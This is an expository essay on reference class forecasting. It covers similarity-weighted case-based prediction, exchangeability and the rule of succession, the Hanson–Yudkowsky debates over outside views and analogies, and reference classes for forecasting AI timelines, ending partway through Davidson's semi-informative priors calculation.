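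The formula's forecast also depends only on the cases' relative similarity, so dividing every weight by ten doesn't change it. A single precedent therefore yields a forecast of 0 or 1 whether its similarity is 0.9 or 0.1, even though one remote case doesn't justify certainty.

### Case-based decision theory

The formula's use in economics grew out of a theory of choice. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people facing an uncertain decision judge each option by how it worked in similar situations. The value of an act a in the present problem p is

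U(a) = Σ s(p,q)·u(r)

The sum covers the past cases in which the person chose a, q is the problem they faced in each, and u(r) is the utility of the result. Because this is a sum and not an average, the number of past cases affects the score. Suppose the hospital has used supplier A on three projects, each with similarity 0.5 to the present one and a utility of 2, and supplier B on one project with similarity 1 and a utility of 2.5. A scores 3 and B scores 2.5, so the hospital picks A, although B's one result was better and came from a more similar case.

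An act the person has never tried scores zero, so zero works as an aspiration level. As long as a familiar act has a positive total, the person may keep choosing it without looking further, which economists call satisficing. If every familiar act has a negative total, the person tries something new.

Gilboa and Schmeidler's *A Theory of Case-Based Decisions* offers the theory as an alternative to expected utility theory for problems where probabilities and a list of the possible states of the world are both missing and hard to construct. An earlier working paper with the same title (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1992) pointed out that the theory assumes neither. *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1997) describes decisions as resting on "analogies to past cases" and extends the theory so that an act's value can also depend on the record of similar acts. A supplier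 the hospital has never used could then benefit from the record of a similar one.

The step from choices to probabilities came later. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, started from a condition on how people combine evidence. If one hospital's records support a 60% chance of recovery and another's support 80%, the pooled records should support something in between. They proved that, given some technical assumptions, anyone whose beliefs always satisfy this condition forms them by a similarity-weighted average. (The proof needs at least three possible outcomes and weights above zero. Separate results cover events with two outcomes and allow zero weights.)

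The condition is easy to accept for two hospitals, but it rules out some reasonable inferences. Thorn's formula combined two survival rates of 80% into 94% by counting each as a separate sign of good health. A forecaster who has to average the two rates can't get a result above 80%.

The theorem also does not determine the weights. *Empirical Similarity*, by Gilboa, Schmeidler and Lieberman, says that its derivation of the formula does not suggest any particular similarity function, or even the function's general form. Both of the hospital's measures satisfy the condition.

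### Estimating the weights from past cases

Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler therefore propose estimating the weights from past cases. They give each recorded characteristic j a weight w(j) and define the distance d between two cases as the square root of Σ w(j)·(difference in j)². The similarity of the two cases is e^(−d), which is 1 when they match on every weighted characteristic and falls toward 0 as the distance grows. They then predict the outcome of each past case from the other cases, and choose the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors.

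Gilboa and colleagues call the resulting probabilities objective, meaning that most reasonable people would agree on them. Mary would need a statistician to choose the form of the similarity function, but not a physician's opinion about which patients resemble her. Someone must still decide which patients and characteristics go into the database.

The hospital's six projects show how past data can fail to determine the weight each characteristic should get. Suppose the hospital records only whether each project was software and whether the hospital ran it. All three software projects were run by others and were late, while all three building projects were run by the hospital and were on time. Any two projects either match on both characteristics or differ on both, so the errors in fitting past projects depend only on the sum of the two weights. Putting all the weight on the kind of work therefore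 fits the past as well as putting it all on who ran the project. The new system is software that the hospital will run itself, so the forecast can be close to 1 if all the weight is on the kind of work and close to 0 if it is all on who runs the project.

The method also has a theoretical problem, which Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge. The condition that justified the average assumes a fixed similarity function, so learning the function from the data violates it. They suggest revising the function only occasionally and using the formula in between, but call this solution "rather awkward".

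Past cases can teach us which similarities to use when we learn from them, which Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) call "second-order induction". They note that statisticians have used similarity-weighted averages since the 1950s, under the name "kernel methods", and that the formula resembles psychologists' models of learning from examples. How well these averages forecast, compared with one or a few cases, has to be tested.

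### Exchangeability

Statisticians who pool cases also make a judgment of similarity, which the mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined precisely. Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster if reordering them would not change any probability the forecaster assigns to their outcomes. If three hospital projects are exchangeable, the forecaster gives "late, late, on time" the same probability as "on time, late, late". Only the number of late projects then matters, not which ones were late.

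De Finetti proved that someone who regards an endless series of cases as exchangeable must reason as if the cases had a fixed but unknown success rate and were otherwise independent. In a 1974 preface, quoted in the Bayesian Spectacles blog post *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)*, he described this result as a bridge between his approach and the older one. Statisticians who take the older approach call the cases "independent and identically distributed", but they also have to decide which cases fit that description.

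A forecast also needs a starting opinion about the unknown rate θ. If every value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, then after k successes in n cases the weight on each value is proportional to θ^k(1 − θ)^(n−k). The average of θ under those weights, and so the chance of success in the next case, is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule of succession gives a forecast of 1/2 with no cases, 2/3 after one success in one case, and 11/12 after ten successes in ten. The first case moves the forecast by 17 percentage points, and the next nine together move it by 25. Under this rule, a precedent is a reference class with one case, and it changes the forecast more than any later case with the same outcome.

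The rule gives the same result as adding two imaginary cases, one success and one failure, to the real ones. This suggests a rough fix for the formula's failure to account for how remote the precedents are. If we add the same two cases to the hospital's table, the first forecast falls from 0.83 to 0.68 (3.0 / 4.4) and the second rises from 0.20 to 0.32 (1.6 / 5.0). A single late project with a similarity of 0.1 now gives a forecast of 0.52 instead of certainty. The fix works only if the weights have an absolute meaning, with 1 for a case that the forecaster regards as exchangeable with the new one.

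The even starting point is also a choice. Huttegger (2016) explains that Carnap's 1950 inductive logic treated all outcomes as equally probable before any observation, and that his later work allowed other starting weights. For two outcomes, the general rule for the chance of success after k successes in n cases is (k + a) / (n + a + b), where a and b are the starting weights for success and failure. If a forecaster thinks an event has a 10% chance and sets a to 1 and b to 9, one success in one case raises the estimate to 2/11, or about 18%, and ten in ten raise it to 11/20, or 55%.

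These figures apply only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. Ten late software projects do not make it 11/12 likely that a car park will be late. If the hospital expects to learn more about its records system from other records systems than from kitchens, it does not regard the six projects as exchangeable and should not simply count them. In 1938 de Finetti introduced a weaker condition for such cases, partial exchangeability, under which a forecaster can reorder cases within each kind, but not across kinds, without changing the probabilities. How much the forecaster should infer about building projects from software projects depends on how alike they take the two kinds to be.

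In his early work, Carnap thought that rationality requires symmetries such as exchangeability. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz disagrees. If twenty tosses alternate perfectly between heads and tails, ending in tails, he thinks heads is more likely next because it would continue the pattern. If the same ten heads and ten tails came in an irregular order, nothing would favor heads. But exchangeability requires the same forecast for both sequences, and the rule of succession gives heads a probability of 1/2 in each case. A forecaster who sees that each records system had a shorter delay than the one before it has a similar reason not to treat them as exchangeable.

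Schwarz (2025) reports in *De Finetti's Gambit* that de Finetti's larger project of explaining objective chance as a product of symmetries in people's beliefs has not won wide acceptance. The point about similarity does not depend on that project, since the reference class problem arises for objective chances too.

### How a second case helps

A precedent can be seen as a class with one member. In *A Treatise on Probability*, the economist John Maynard Keynes (1921) argued that a new instance helps only by differing from the earlier ones in respects that the conclusion treats as irrelevant. He was answering David Hume, who had observed that no things are more alike than eggs, yet we rely on their taste only after trying many of them. Hume asked what reasoning would support a conclusion from a hundred instances but not from one, if the hundred were no different from the one. Keynes answered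 that none would. He thought Hume should have varied the instances by trying eggs in town and in the country, in January and in June.

Keynes used "positive analogy" for what all the instances share and "negative analogy" for the ways they differ. Suppose every egg so far has been good, fresh and from the same farm. Freshness or the farm might explain why they are good. A fresh, good egg from another farm rules out the farm as the explanation, and Keynes held that one such instance can be stronger evidence than many that differ less. He granted that more instances help when we know little about them, but only because each new one may differ in some way we haven't noticed.

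His formula shows how large the effect can be. If a generalization starts with probability p, and q is the probability of seeing all the favorable instances if it is false, then its new probability is p / [p + q(1 − p)]. Suppose we give "all the eggs in this shop are good" a 10% chance, and think that if it is false, each egg has an independent 50% chance of being good. One good egg raises the 10% to 18%, and ten good eggs raise it to 99%. Ten bites of one good egg leave it at 18%, because after the first bite we could have predicted how the other nine would taste.

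Keynes was discussing generalizations that a single exception refutes, and he left statistical ones for later in the book, but the same worry applies to base rates. The hospital's wing, car park and kitchen may have had the same director and the same builder, in which case they are closer to one independent case than to three. Treating them as one project with a weight of 0.9 raises the forecast under measure two from 0.20 to 0.6 / 1.5, or 0.40. The weighted average doesn't account for this overlap, because it depends on how similar each past case is to the new one and not on how similar the past cases are to each other.

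This is compatible with exchangeability, which treats the cases as interchangeable. Exchangeable cases can differ in any way that we don't expect to affect the outcome. Trying varied eggs, as Keynes suggests, is a way to test that expectation.

### Counting shared properties

Some philosophers have tried to reduce analogy to sampling properties instead of cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), John Stuart Mill held that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, there is a 0.9 probability that the second has any further property of the first. Roy Harrod developed the idea in 1956 by treating the known properties of the first thing as a random sample of all its properties. In a table with one row for each case and one column for each property, counting down one column gives a base rate, while Mill and Harrod compare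 two rows.

The encyclopedia raises two objections. The first is that there is no settled way to count properties, which is also the difficulty behind Watanabe's theorem. The second is that the known properties are not a random sample, because people who propose an analogy list the similarities and their critics list the differences.

Both objections have counterparts for reference classes. Gilboa and colleagues ask, for example, whether a war that lasts three years is one case or three, and a forecaster can select cases as a debater selects similarities. But reference classes have the advantage that their cases can sometimes be listed in full. If a hospital group keeps a register of every project it has started, a forecaster can count them all or draw some at random, whereas no such list exists for all the properties of a hospital.

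### Where the equivalence stops

A class also shows the spread of outcomes, which a single case cannot. Fox recalled that the surviving curriculum teams took seven to ten years, and this range gave Kahneman a rough idea of how wrong a point forecast could be. He could not have got that from one team that took eight years. A class also allows a rough check on the similarity measure, by predicting each member from the others, which is impossible with only one precedent.

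A weighted average, however, cannot fall outside the range of the outcomes it averages. Gilboa and colleagues imagine many cases at each of four levels of some characteristic, with the event happening in 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of them. Most people would forecast about 50% at the fifth level, but a weighted average of the four rates cannot exceed 40%. To forecast 50%, people need a theory, even if it is only that the trend will continue.

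They also exclude cases that affect one another. The last war in a region may change the chance of the next one, because governments draw lessons from it and some of them got what they wanted. A count of past wars leaves out this effect. A historian who reasons from the latest war alone could allow for it, but only by tracing what that war changed.

Some arguments from precedent show only that an idea is worth investigating. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve ways in which lightning resembles the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its color, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Sharp points attract the fluid, and Franklin asked whether they would attract lightning too. He concluded, "Let the experiment be made." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes such arguments from those that give an idea a degree of probability, which are the only kind a weighted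 average can express.

The formula also leaves out causes. Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, distinguished the "horizontal" relations in an analogy, which are the similarities between two cases, from the "vertical" relations, which connect features within each case. A similarity measure summarizes the horizontal relations in one number. Paul Bartha later argued that anyone drawing a good analogy must start with the vertical relations, by explaining how the known features of the past case are connected with its outcome, and then check that nothing known about the new case breaks that connection.

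Knowledge of this kind can reverse what a precedent implies. Suppose the hospital abroad was late because its clerks had to type in thirty years of paper files, but our hospital scanned its files long ago. The late project is now some reason to expect ours to finish early. The formula cannot express this, because adding a past case with an outcome of 1 either raises the forecast or leaves it unchanged. Setting the case's weight to zero would only discard it.

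Courts reason this way when they apply precedents. In *Donoghue v. Stevenson* (1932), the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer, partly because a consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. Later judges extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. They did not apply it to a workman hurt by a defective crane, because that reason for liability was missing: he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about the defects.

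A causal account of one case can be wrong. The clerks and their paper files may not be the real cause, only what the project's managers blamed afterward. The hospital could check by comparing other records systems that began with scanned files with those that did not, but it would need a reference class to do so.

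## When does a reference class become an analogy?

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, began arguing in 2005 about how far a new case can differ from past ones before counting those cases becomes mere analogy. Both accept that the outside view works for school curricula. Yudkowsky thinks a new case can differ only a little, and he eventually proposed a rule for finding the limit. Hanson thinks comparing quite different things can be sound if the comparison uses the right features.

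### The 2005 exchange

The argument took place on the extropy-chat email list. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, quoted a book review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers that described Kahneman and Tversky's two ways of forecasting. Yudkowsky (2005) replied that no past situation was similar enough to the arrival of AI to permit an outside view of its date. He held that an outside view needs data that are close to independent and identically distributed, like repeated tosses of one coin. He argued that analogies don't meet that standard and that people tend to choose them after deciding what the result ought to be. He didn't recommend an inside view either, because he thought anyone who put a number on the date was bound to fail.

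Hanson answered that the paper they were discussing set no such condition, and he suggested a class that would include AI. Its members were all the cases in which someone had predicted an event and said it was unlike anything that existed. A researcher could find out how many of those events happened and how long they took, which Hanson thought would give a useful estimate even with no other information. The researcher could then record other characteristics of the predictions and run a multiple regression to estimate how much each one matters when the others are held fixed.

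Yudkowsky thought a forecaster can't do this. In his view, the outside view had worked for the curriculum team because its reference class was obvious. Hanson had made up his class after the question came up, with a fair idea of what the data would show. Yudkowsky asked why the class shouldn't be predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names, like Hanson's, end in N. Nobody had a ready-made list of such predictions either. Whoever compiled one would have to decide which instances were relevant, and would probably remember whichever successes or failures suited their thesis. With a real outside view, a forecaster can look up or ask a specialist "what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing". Yudkowsky argued that picking analogies to support an argument is a different activity, even when it is described in statistical terms.

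He declined to say what makes a class obvious. He expected people to argue that their favorite class met any criteria he listed, or that an inconvenient class did not, and each criterion would give them another chance to reason toward the answer they wanted.

Hanson replied by quoting Kahneman and Lovallo's warning that people treat important decisions as unique even when they have information about similar ones. He also said that anyone can do statistics on any dataset by choosing a family of models, assigning starting probabilities and updating them on the data. Some families work better than others, and he granted that people may bias the result if they discard items because of which way those items would move it. But he thought the inside view was so often bad that even a crude outside view would usually be a big improvement. He compared this to simple linear models, which often beat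 human intuition although the world isn't linear.

Hanson was right that the cases need not be nearly identical. Mary's physician can learn from patients who differ from her, for example by using a regression. But his point about datasets doesn't remove Yudkowsky's main worry, because bias can enter when someone decides what data to collect. His other argument compares outside views with inside views, and Yudkowsky was defending neither for the date of AI. Even if the outside view's crude estimate is better than the inside view's, it may still be too poor to act on.

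Yudkowsky's own example doesn't clearly meet his standard. Fox had no statistical paper to consult, so he recalled the earlier teams from memory, which is how Yudkowsky feared Hanson's list would be made. One advantage of the curriculum case, which Yudkowsky didn't mention, is that Fox had just given an optimistic estimate of his own, so he was hardly choosing the earlier teams to support it. This is good evidence that he didn't fit the class to his conclusion, but it doesn't show that the class was the right one.

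### Sleep or a candle

In Plato's *Phaedo*, Socrates argues that sleeping comes from waking and waking from sleeping. He says that death comes from life in the same way, so life must also come from death, and our souls must survive. *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008) rewrites the conversation as one between a Plato who has heard of the research on forecasting and a skeptic called Phaecrinon.

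When Phaecrinon objects that death and sleep are different things, Plato accuses him of taking the inside view. He says software managers make the same excuse when they claim that their project is different because their programmers are better. Phaecrinon answers that Kahneman was generalizing over things almost as alike as tosses of one coin. Plato replies that this is just another difference, and so another excuse, but he could give that reply to any objection, including a correct one.

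Phaecrinon then asks about engineers, who had to know which of many possible designs would land on the Moon before any craft had done so. They worked from detailed models of the parts. Plato allows this because engineers have a record of successful calculations, so we use an outside view to decide when to trust their inside view. Phaecrinon takes this as an admission that the preference for outside views has limits.

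Phaecrinon also offers a rival class, asking why death should be like sleep and not like a candle, which burns down, goes out and does not light again the next day. Plato replies that life is self-evidently a cyclical process, and that if people could argue about reference classes, software managers would put their own projects in the class of projects that finished on time. Phaecrinon answers that calling several different things "cyclical processes" does not make them random draws from a single barrel.

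Plato's reference class, sleeping and waking, is large. A man who has fallen asleep and woken up 10,000 times can use the rule of succession to estimate a 10,001/10,002 chance that he will wake from his next sleep. He can rely on that estimate tonight, but another 10,000 nights would not make it a better guide to what follows death. An argument can therefore draw on a huge number of cases and still be an analogy in Yudkowsky's sense, because adding cases does not make any of them more similar to the new one.

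Phaecrinon's alternative is to reason about how the new thing works inside. People who disagree about a mechanism can at least look for a test, but he sees no way to test whether life is more importantly similar to sleep or to a candle. He calls predicting a textbook from other textbooks straightforward, reasoning about the insides of a strange process difficult, and arguing from surface resemblances hopeless. He admits that sometimes neither view will help.

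Yudkowsky's dialogue ends with a good objection from Plato. Even if it is easier to argue about mechanisms, Plato says, people who reach agreement that way may be agreeing on something foolish, and either of two conflicting outside views might have been more reliable. The dialogue doesn't offer evidence about which kind of reasoning does better on strange cases.

### Hanson's hammer

Hanson (2008) disliked the contrast between surface analogies and inside views. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, he proposed that both sides were choosing abstractions, descriptions that neglect some details of a thing and emphasize others. His example was a hammer. To work out how much energy it delivers, we need its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil. To work out the cost of carrying it in a tool kit, we need its volume and mass. If we want to hang it on a wall as decoration, its texture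 and color balance matter. To predict who will be holding it, we would ask who owns it and whom they know.

Whether something is similar to a hammer depends on why we are asking. Hanson imagined comparing a hammer with a mask because they have similar textures and colors. This would be a surface analogy for someone packing a tool kit, but a "deep inside" analysis for someone choosing wall art. He concluded that no feature is deep or superficial in itself. He considered an analogy bad when the features it uses give too little insight for the purpose at hand.

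This is close to Goodman's example of the luggage at the airport. On this view, the weakest version of the critics' claim is true, because people who choose an abstraction are deciding which resemblances count. But Hanson was more hopeful than Goodman, because we already have many abstractions that have proved useful for particular purposes, and we use them to apply what we learn about some things to others. An economist who compares farming with industry is therefore better placed than Plato, provided that economists have found the features used in the comparison useful before.

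The proviso is hard to meet for a new kind of event. Hanson claimed that studies of innovation and economic growth supply suitable abstractions for the future creation of machine minds, while Yudkowsky preferred to classify changes by what was doing the designing, such as evolution or human engineers. Hanson acknowledged that the remaining issue was which abstractions to use for this purpose. Resolving it would take the kind of experience we have with hammers. We know that mass affects how hard a hammer is to carry because people have carried many heavy things, but nobody has watched several kinds of machine mind arrive and noted which features of earlier transitions were informative.

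### Reference class tennis

Reference class tennis is a dispute in which each side puts the same event in a different class and neither can settle which class is right. Yudkowsky seems to have introduced the name in November 2009, in the first comment on a LessWrong post by a user called taw. taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, had noticed that climate scientists could belong to the class of mainstream scientists, who are usually right, or to the class of scientists in highly politicized fields, or to the class of people who predict doom on scientific grounds. taw gave each class a very different record of success, going by impressions and a few examples and not by a count. The post concluded that the choice is subjective unless the parties agree on a class in advance, as they reasonably can when forecasting the cost of public projects. (One reader answered with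 a bear. It is a land mammal, and most land mammals are harmless, but it is also a carnivorous predator, and most of those are not.)

In his comment, Yudkowsky suggested that these disputes arise because people's beliefs come partly from intuitions they can't inspect, which they try to convey by pointing to cases that seem similar to them. He usually stopped comparing cases and looked at the causes inside the thing itself. taw asked for evidence that this did much better than chance where other methods failed. Hanson was also skeptical, and wanted a list of past topics showing what each style of analysis had suggested at the time and who turned out to be right, which he noted would mean taking an outside view of the question.

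Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, returned to the experiments that had given the outside view its reputation. In one, people who described exactly where and when they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who simply gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before, on average. In another, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before, as they reported having done on similar tasks in the past. These students would have predicted more accurately if they had recalled when they finished last time and used that answer without further thought.

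Yudkowsky thought that the last step, stopping, was justified only because there were many past cases, they were as similar to one another as to the new one, and presumably much the same forces produced each result. He compared them to balls drawn from a single barrel. He complained that other people were citing these experiments as authority to tell their opponents that arguments about the details of AI would only make a forecast worse, though a study of homework doesn't show that.

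He also complained that the outcome of such a dispute teaches us little. Whatever happens, people can say afterward that the event resembled the past case with the matching outcome and differed from the others. If the patient dies for good, they can say that death was like the candle. The outcome shows who was right about the event, but it gives no general method for picking the class next time.

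Hanson protested in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments and was not trying to end the conversation. He now described outside and inside views as the ends of a continuum. Outside views use features that are nearer the surface and widely known to be useful, while inside views use features internal to the case and longer chains of inference. Yudkowsky asked what was supposed to happen after one person says that his class is better because his features are nearer the surface. He proposed that both sides describe the underlying events without labels and see how much they imply about the new one.

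The problem of what counts as "obvious" came up again in the same comments, over whether aliens would be friendly. To Hanson, the obvious outside view came from previous examples of contact. Yudkowsky asked why it wasn't equally obvious to draw a line through those examples, showing contacts becoming more peaceful as technology advanced, and extend it to very peaceful aliens. He used this forecast, which he didn't believe, to show that two people can start from the same events and find different outside views obvious, so his own 2005 standard couldn't settle the matter either.

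A well-supported explanation can settle whether a case belongs in a reference class. Armstrong (2017), in *The Outside View isn't magic*, uses the example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. If a government rewards schools for better test scores, schools find ways to raise scores without teaching more. Someone who knew only that many targets had failed might expect the same of a central bank that tries to raise national output by changing interest rates. But the law depends on people who can manipulate the measure and gain by doing so. A shoe factory contributes so little to national output that its manager has no reason to falsify sales to influence the bank. Knowing this, we don't need to argue about whether the bank belongs in the class. But Armstrong's remedy requires a good model of the process, and people usually play reference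 class tennis when they don't have one.

### A rule for telling them apart

By 2021, forecasters were using "outside view" for much more than reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier urged others to use outside views more, had heard people apply the term to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for bias and distrusting claims that sound weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he worried that people trusted the other methods because of experiments that had not tested them. The EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view* cites his proposal that people avoid both terms and use less ambiguous ones.

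One of his replacements was "analogy", which he described as a reference class held to lower standards, with fewer cases and weaker similarities. Yudkowsky commented that people would start calling their analogies reference classes, so he proposed a rule. If the new case differs more from the members of the class than they differ from one another, the forecaster is making an analogy, not taking an outside view. The rule made explicit what he had implied in 2010 when writing about homework.

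The rule needs a way to measure dissimilarity. Suppose a hospital compares a new project with four past ones and measures dissimilarity by the average gap between them. The gap could be in the number of departments involved or in the budget.

| Feature | Past projects | Average gap between past projects | New project | Its average gap from the past projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Departments involved | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.67 | 9 | 6.5 |
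| Budget, in millions of dollars | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 6.67 | 7 | 4 |

The six gaps in the first row are 1, 2, 3, 1, 2 and 1, which average 1.67. The new project is much further than that from the past projects, so it fails the test by number of departments, and the comparison is an analogy. The second row covers the same five projects, but the new project passes by budget because its average gap of 4 is smaller than 6.67.

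If the hospital uses both features, it still has to choose how to weight them. If it adds the gaps together, the past projects are 8.33 apart and the new one is 10.5 away, so the new project fails. But if it records budgets in units of $100,000 instead of $1 million, the budget gaps become ten times as large, the totals become 68.3 and 46.5, and the new project passes. The hospital needs a view about what makes projects late to decide how many departments are equivalent to a million dollars. If it tried to avoid weighting by counting every possible feature, all pairs would be equally dissimilar, by Watanabe's theorem. Any case could then join any class, because it would never be further from the members than they are from each other.

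Another weakness comes from comparing the new case with the spread of the class. Suppose the hospital adds a fifth past project that involved 20 departments. The average gap between the past projects rises from 1.67 to 8, while the new project's average distance from them is 7.4. The new project now passes on the number of departments, although it is no more like the original four than before. A forecaster could therefore get a remote case to pass by adding an even more unusual one to the class.

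The rule is still useful if the forecaster has to fix the measure and the class before applying it. It then stops people from overlooking differences between their favorite cases while insisting on equally large differences elsewhere. It also gives no support to a single precedent, since a class of one has no gaps between members. For a single numerical feature, it tends to catch forecasts that go beyond the range of past cases. The project with nine departments lies outside that range until the hospital adds the project with 20, whereas the $7 million budget lies in the middle. A reader of an earlier LessWrong post, Muehlhauser's *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), suggested that whether a case lies inside the range is the distinction that matters, because outside views are far more reliable with data on both sides of the case. That is plausible, but the forecaster must still choose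 which feature to use when looking for data on both sides.

### A difference of degree

Yudkowsky insisted that in the successful experiments the new case really came from the same bag as the old ones, not just arguably the same bag. His example was using previous years to predict how late this year's Christmas presents will be. Another commenter doubted that this was different in kind. This year is not a random draw from past years, so treating it as one is also a judgment, although a much easier one than any about AI. The commenter asked whether to count the last ten years, all the years since reaching adulthood, or every year of one's life.

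The choice of period can change the base rate. Suppose a woman of forty was late with her presents in two of the last ten years and in nine of the ten before that. Her base rate is 20% over ten years and 55% over twenty. If she was often late during her twenties because she worked in a shop every December, and has since changed jobs, the shorter period is the better guide. Like Venn, who knew something about lungs, we can judge this because we know something about what delayed her.

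Some readers deny that there is any line between reference classes and analogies. One of Muehlhauser's readers argued that every model is an analogy, even the inference that the thing in your pocket is your wallet because it was your wallet five seconds ago. A commenter on *In Defense of the Outside View* made the reverse claim, that all views are outside views. Both positions may be defensible, but neither helps decide how much to trust a forecast. The wallet inference is far more reliable than Plato's argument about souls, which is close to worthless, even if both are analogies. If the difference is one of degree, the useful question is how remote the cases are, and Yudkowsky's objection to remote comparisons doesn't require a sharp boundary.

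Others preferred to keep the term and change the article. Muehlhauser recommended in 2013 that people say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", and Michael Aird made the same suggestion in 2021. A critic of Kokotajlo's proposal adopted the suggestion in a comment on his post, admitting that he had written "the outside view" when relying on one particular class. One of Muehlhauser's readers observed that mathematicians similarly say "an algebraic closure" rather than "the algebraic closure" when there are several they could use, which reminds them that they have made a choice. Kokotajlo himself thought that the term "reference class" would have the same effect, because it prompts people to ask which class and why that one.

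Muehlhauser also recommended using several classes and weighting them by how relevant they seem. Someone choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city might combine online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. Using several classes protects against relying on one bad comparison, but weighting them by relevance still requires a judgment of similarity. One reader asked whether combining many outside views amounts to taking an inside view. Another answered that it does, and that picking a single one as "your Personal Favorite" does too.

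In a practical version of this dispute, *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* (2025) argues that AI tools are making familiar base rates obsolete, because those rates come from people who worked without such help. It compares the old rates to travel times from the age of horses. On this view, someone who designs a programming language with AI no longer belongs with solo designers but with designers who lead a team of tireless engineers. The essay tells readers to look for shared causes rather than superficial resemblance. Near the end, it turns to the people who lived through the invention of writing, the industrial revolution and the rise of computers, and calls these imperfect analogies that may still hold lessons.

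The essay's case for changing classes is stronger for some outcomes than for others. Its author accepts that a startup can still find no customers and a new language can still attract no users, and expects the chance of total failure to stay about the same, but argues that successes will be larger and come sooner. If that is right, a founder can keep using the old class to estimate the chance of failure, but needs a different one to estimate how long the work will take.

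## Which past cases have been counted as like AI, and what did each choice imply?

Forecasters have compared advanced AI with failed prophecies, the invention of farming, unsolved mathematical conjectures and electricity. The comparison with failed prophecies suggests that AI will never transform the world, while the one with farming suggests that it could make the economy double every week or two. Some comparisons address whether a transformation will come, others when it will come or how quickly people will put AI to use. The most detailed forecasts of 2026 rely mainly on trends within AI, but anyone who extends a trend still has to judge which past years the coming ones will resemble.

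### New worlds and growth spurts

taw, the LessWrong user whose post prompted the phrase "reference class tennis", made the bluntest comparison. It concerned the Singularity, the idea that machines more intelligent than people will abruptly transform the world. As Yudkowsky reported in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, taw put it in the class of "beliefs in coming of a new world, be it good or evil", and alleged that such beliefs had come true 0% of the time. Yudkowsky's example of a member was the apocalypse in the Book of Daniel.

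The members of this class share only the fact that somebody expected a new world, for whatever reason, so a prophet's vision counts the same as an engineer's calculation. The 0% is also doubtful. Several of taw's readers pointed out that the industrial revolution did bring a new world, and one thought that most of the industrialists who got rich from it had understood this at the time. Even if every belief in the class had failed, the chance of the next one coming true need not be zero. After 200 failures in 200 cases, the rule of succession gives a chance of 1 in 202, or about 0.5%.

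Hanson's reference class consists of events instead of beliefs, specifically four occasions when something began to grow much faster than anything had before. The dates and doubling times below are his, as Yudkowsky gives them, and the last column is calculated from them by division.

| Growth mode | Start | What doubled | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 550 million BC | Brain size | 34 million years | |
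| Human hunters | 2 million BC | Population | 230,000 years | 148 times |
| Farming | 4700 BC | Number of farmers | 860 years | 267 times |
| Industry | About 1730 | The economy | 58 years at first, about 15 now | 15 times at first, 57 times now |

Hanson extrapolated that the economy would double every one to two weeks in the next growth mode, which requires assumptions beyond the figures in the table. If the economy now doubles every 15 years and the next speed-up is 57, 148 or 267 times, the new doubling time is about three months, five weeks or three weeks, respectively. If the next speed-up only matches industry's initial one, the doubling time is about a year. With three past speed-ups to compare, the forecast depends heavily on which one the forecaster expects to recur.

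The comparison also leaves out a change in what was growing, which was first brain size, then population, and then economic output. To treat these as one series, we have to assume that they all measure some deeper quantity. And because the class includes only transitions that happened, it can suggest how fast growth would be after a new transition, but not how likely a new transition is.

Yudkowsky thought the differences were too large for the extrapolation to work. To show how easily someone could reply with a different reference class, he offered one of his own, changes in what does the designing. Its two earlier members were the shift from nonlife to life and the shift from evolution's designs to human ones. He drew the lesson that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will end up "looking pathetically overconservative". This class gives no date or rate of growth, but Yudkowsky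 preferred to reason about causes and didn't want to rely on it anyway.

### Davidson's four classes

The most explicit attempt to forecast AI from reference classes is *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021) by Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on risks from advanced AI. Davidson set out to estimate when someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asked the reader to imagine going into isolation in 1956, when AI research began at Dartmouth, and learning only how much work and computing power went into the field each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. He then asked what probability such a person, in 2021, should give to AGI being developed by the end of 2036.

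Davidson began with the rule of succession. If each year is one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance of AGI was 1/66 in the next year and about 20% by 2036. He rejected this answer because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, although ambitious research projects rarely succeed right away. The result also depends on the length of an attempt. The ten-year figure becomes 83% with two-year attempts and 99% with one-month attempts.

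His remedy was to replace the initial 1/2 with a smaller number, which he called the first-trial probability. This is the chance that the first year of effort succeeds. Suppose it is 1/N. In his preferred version, the chance for the next year after n failed years is

1 / (N + n)

This is the general rule given earlier, (k + a) / (n + a + b), with no successes, a = 1 and b = N − 1. To get the chance of success within the next m years, we multiply together each year's chance of failure and subtract the product from 1. Most of the terms cancel, which leaves

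m / (N + n + m − 1)

For 2036, n is 64 and m is 16, so the chance is 16 / (N + 79). If the first-trial probability is 1/300, N is 300 and the chance is 16/379, or 4.2%.

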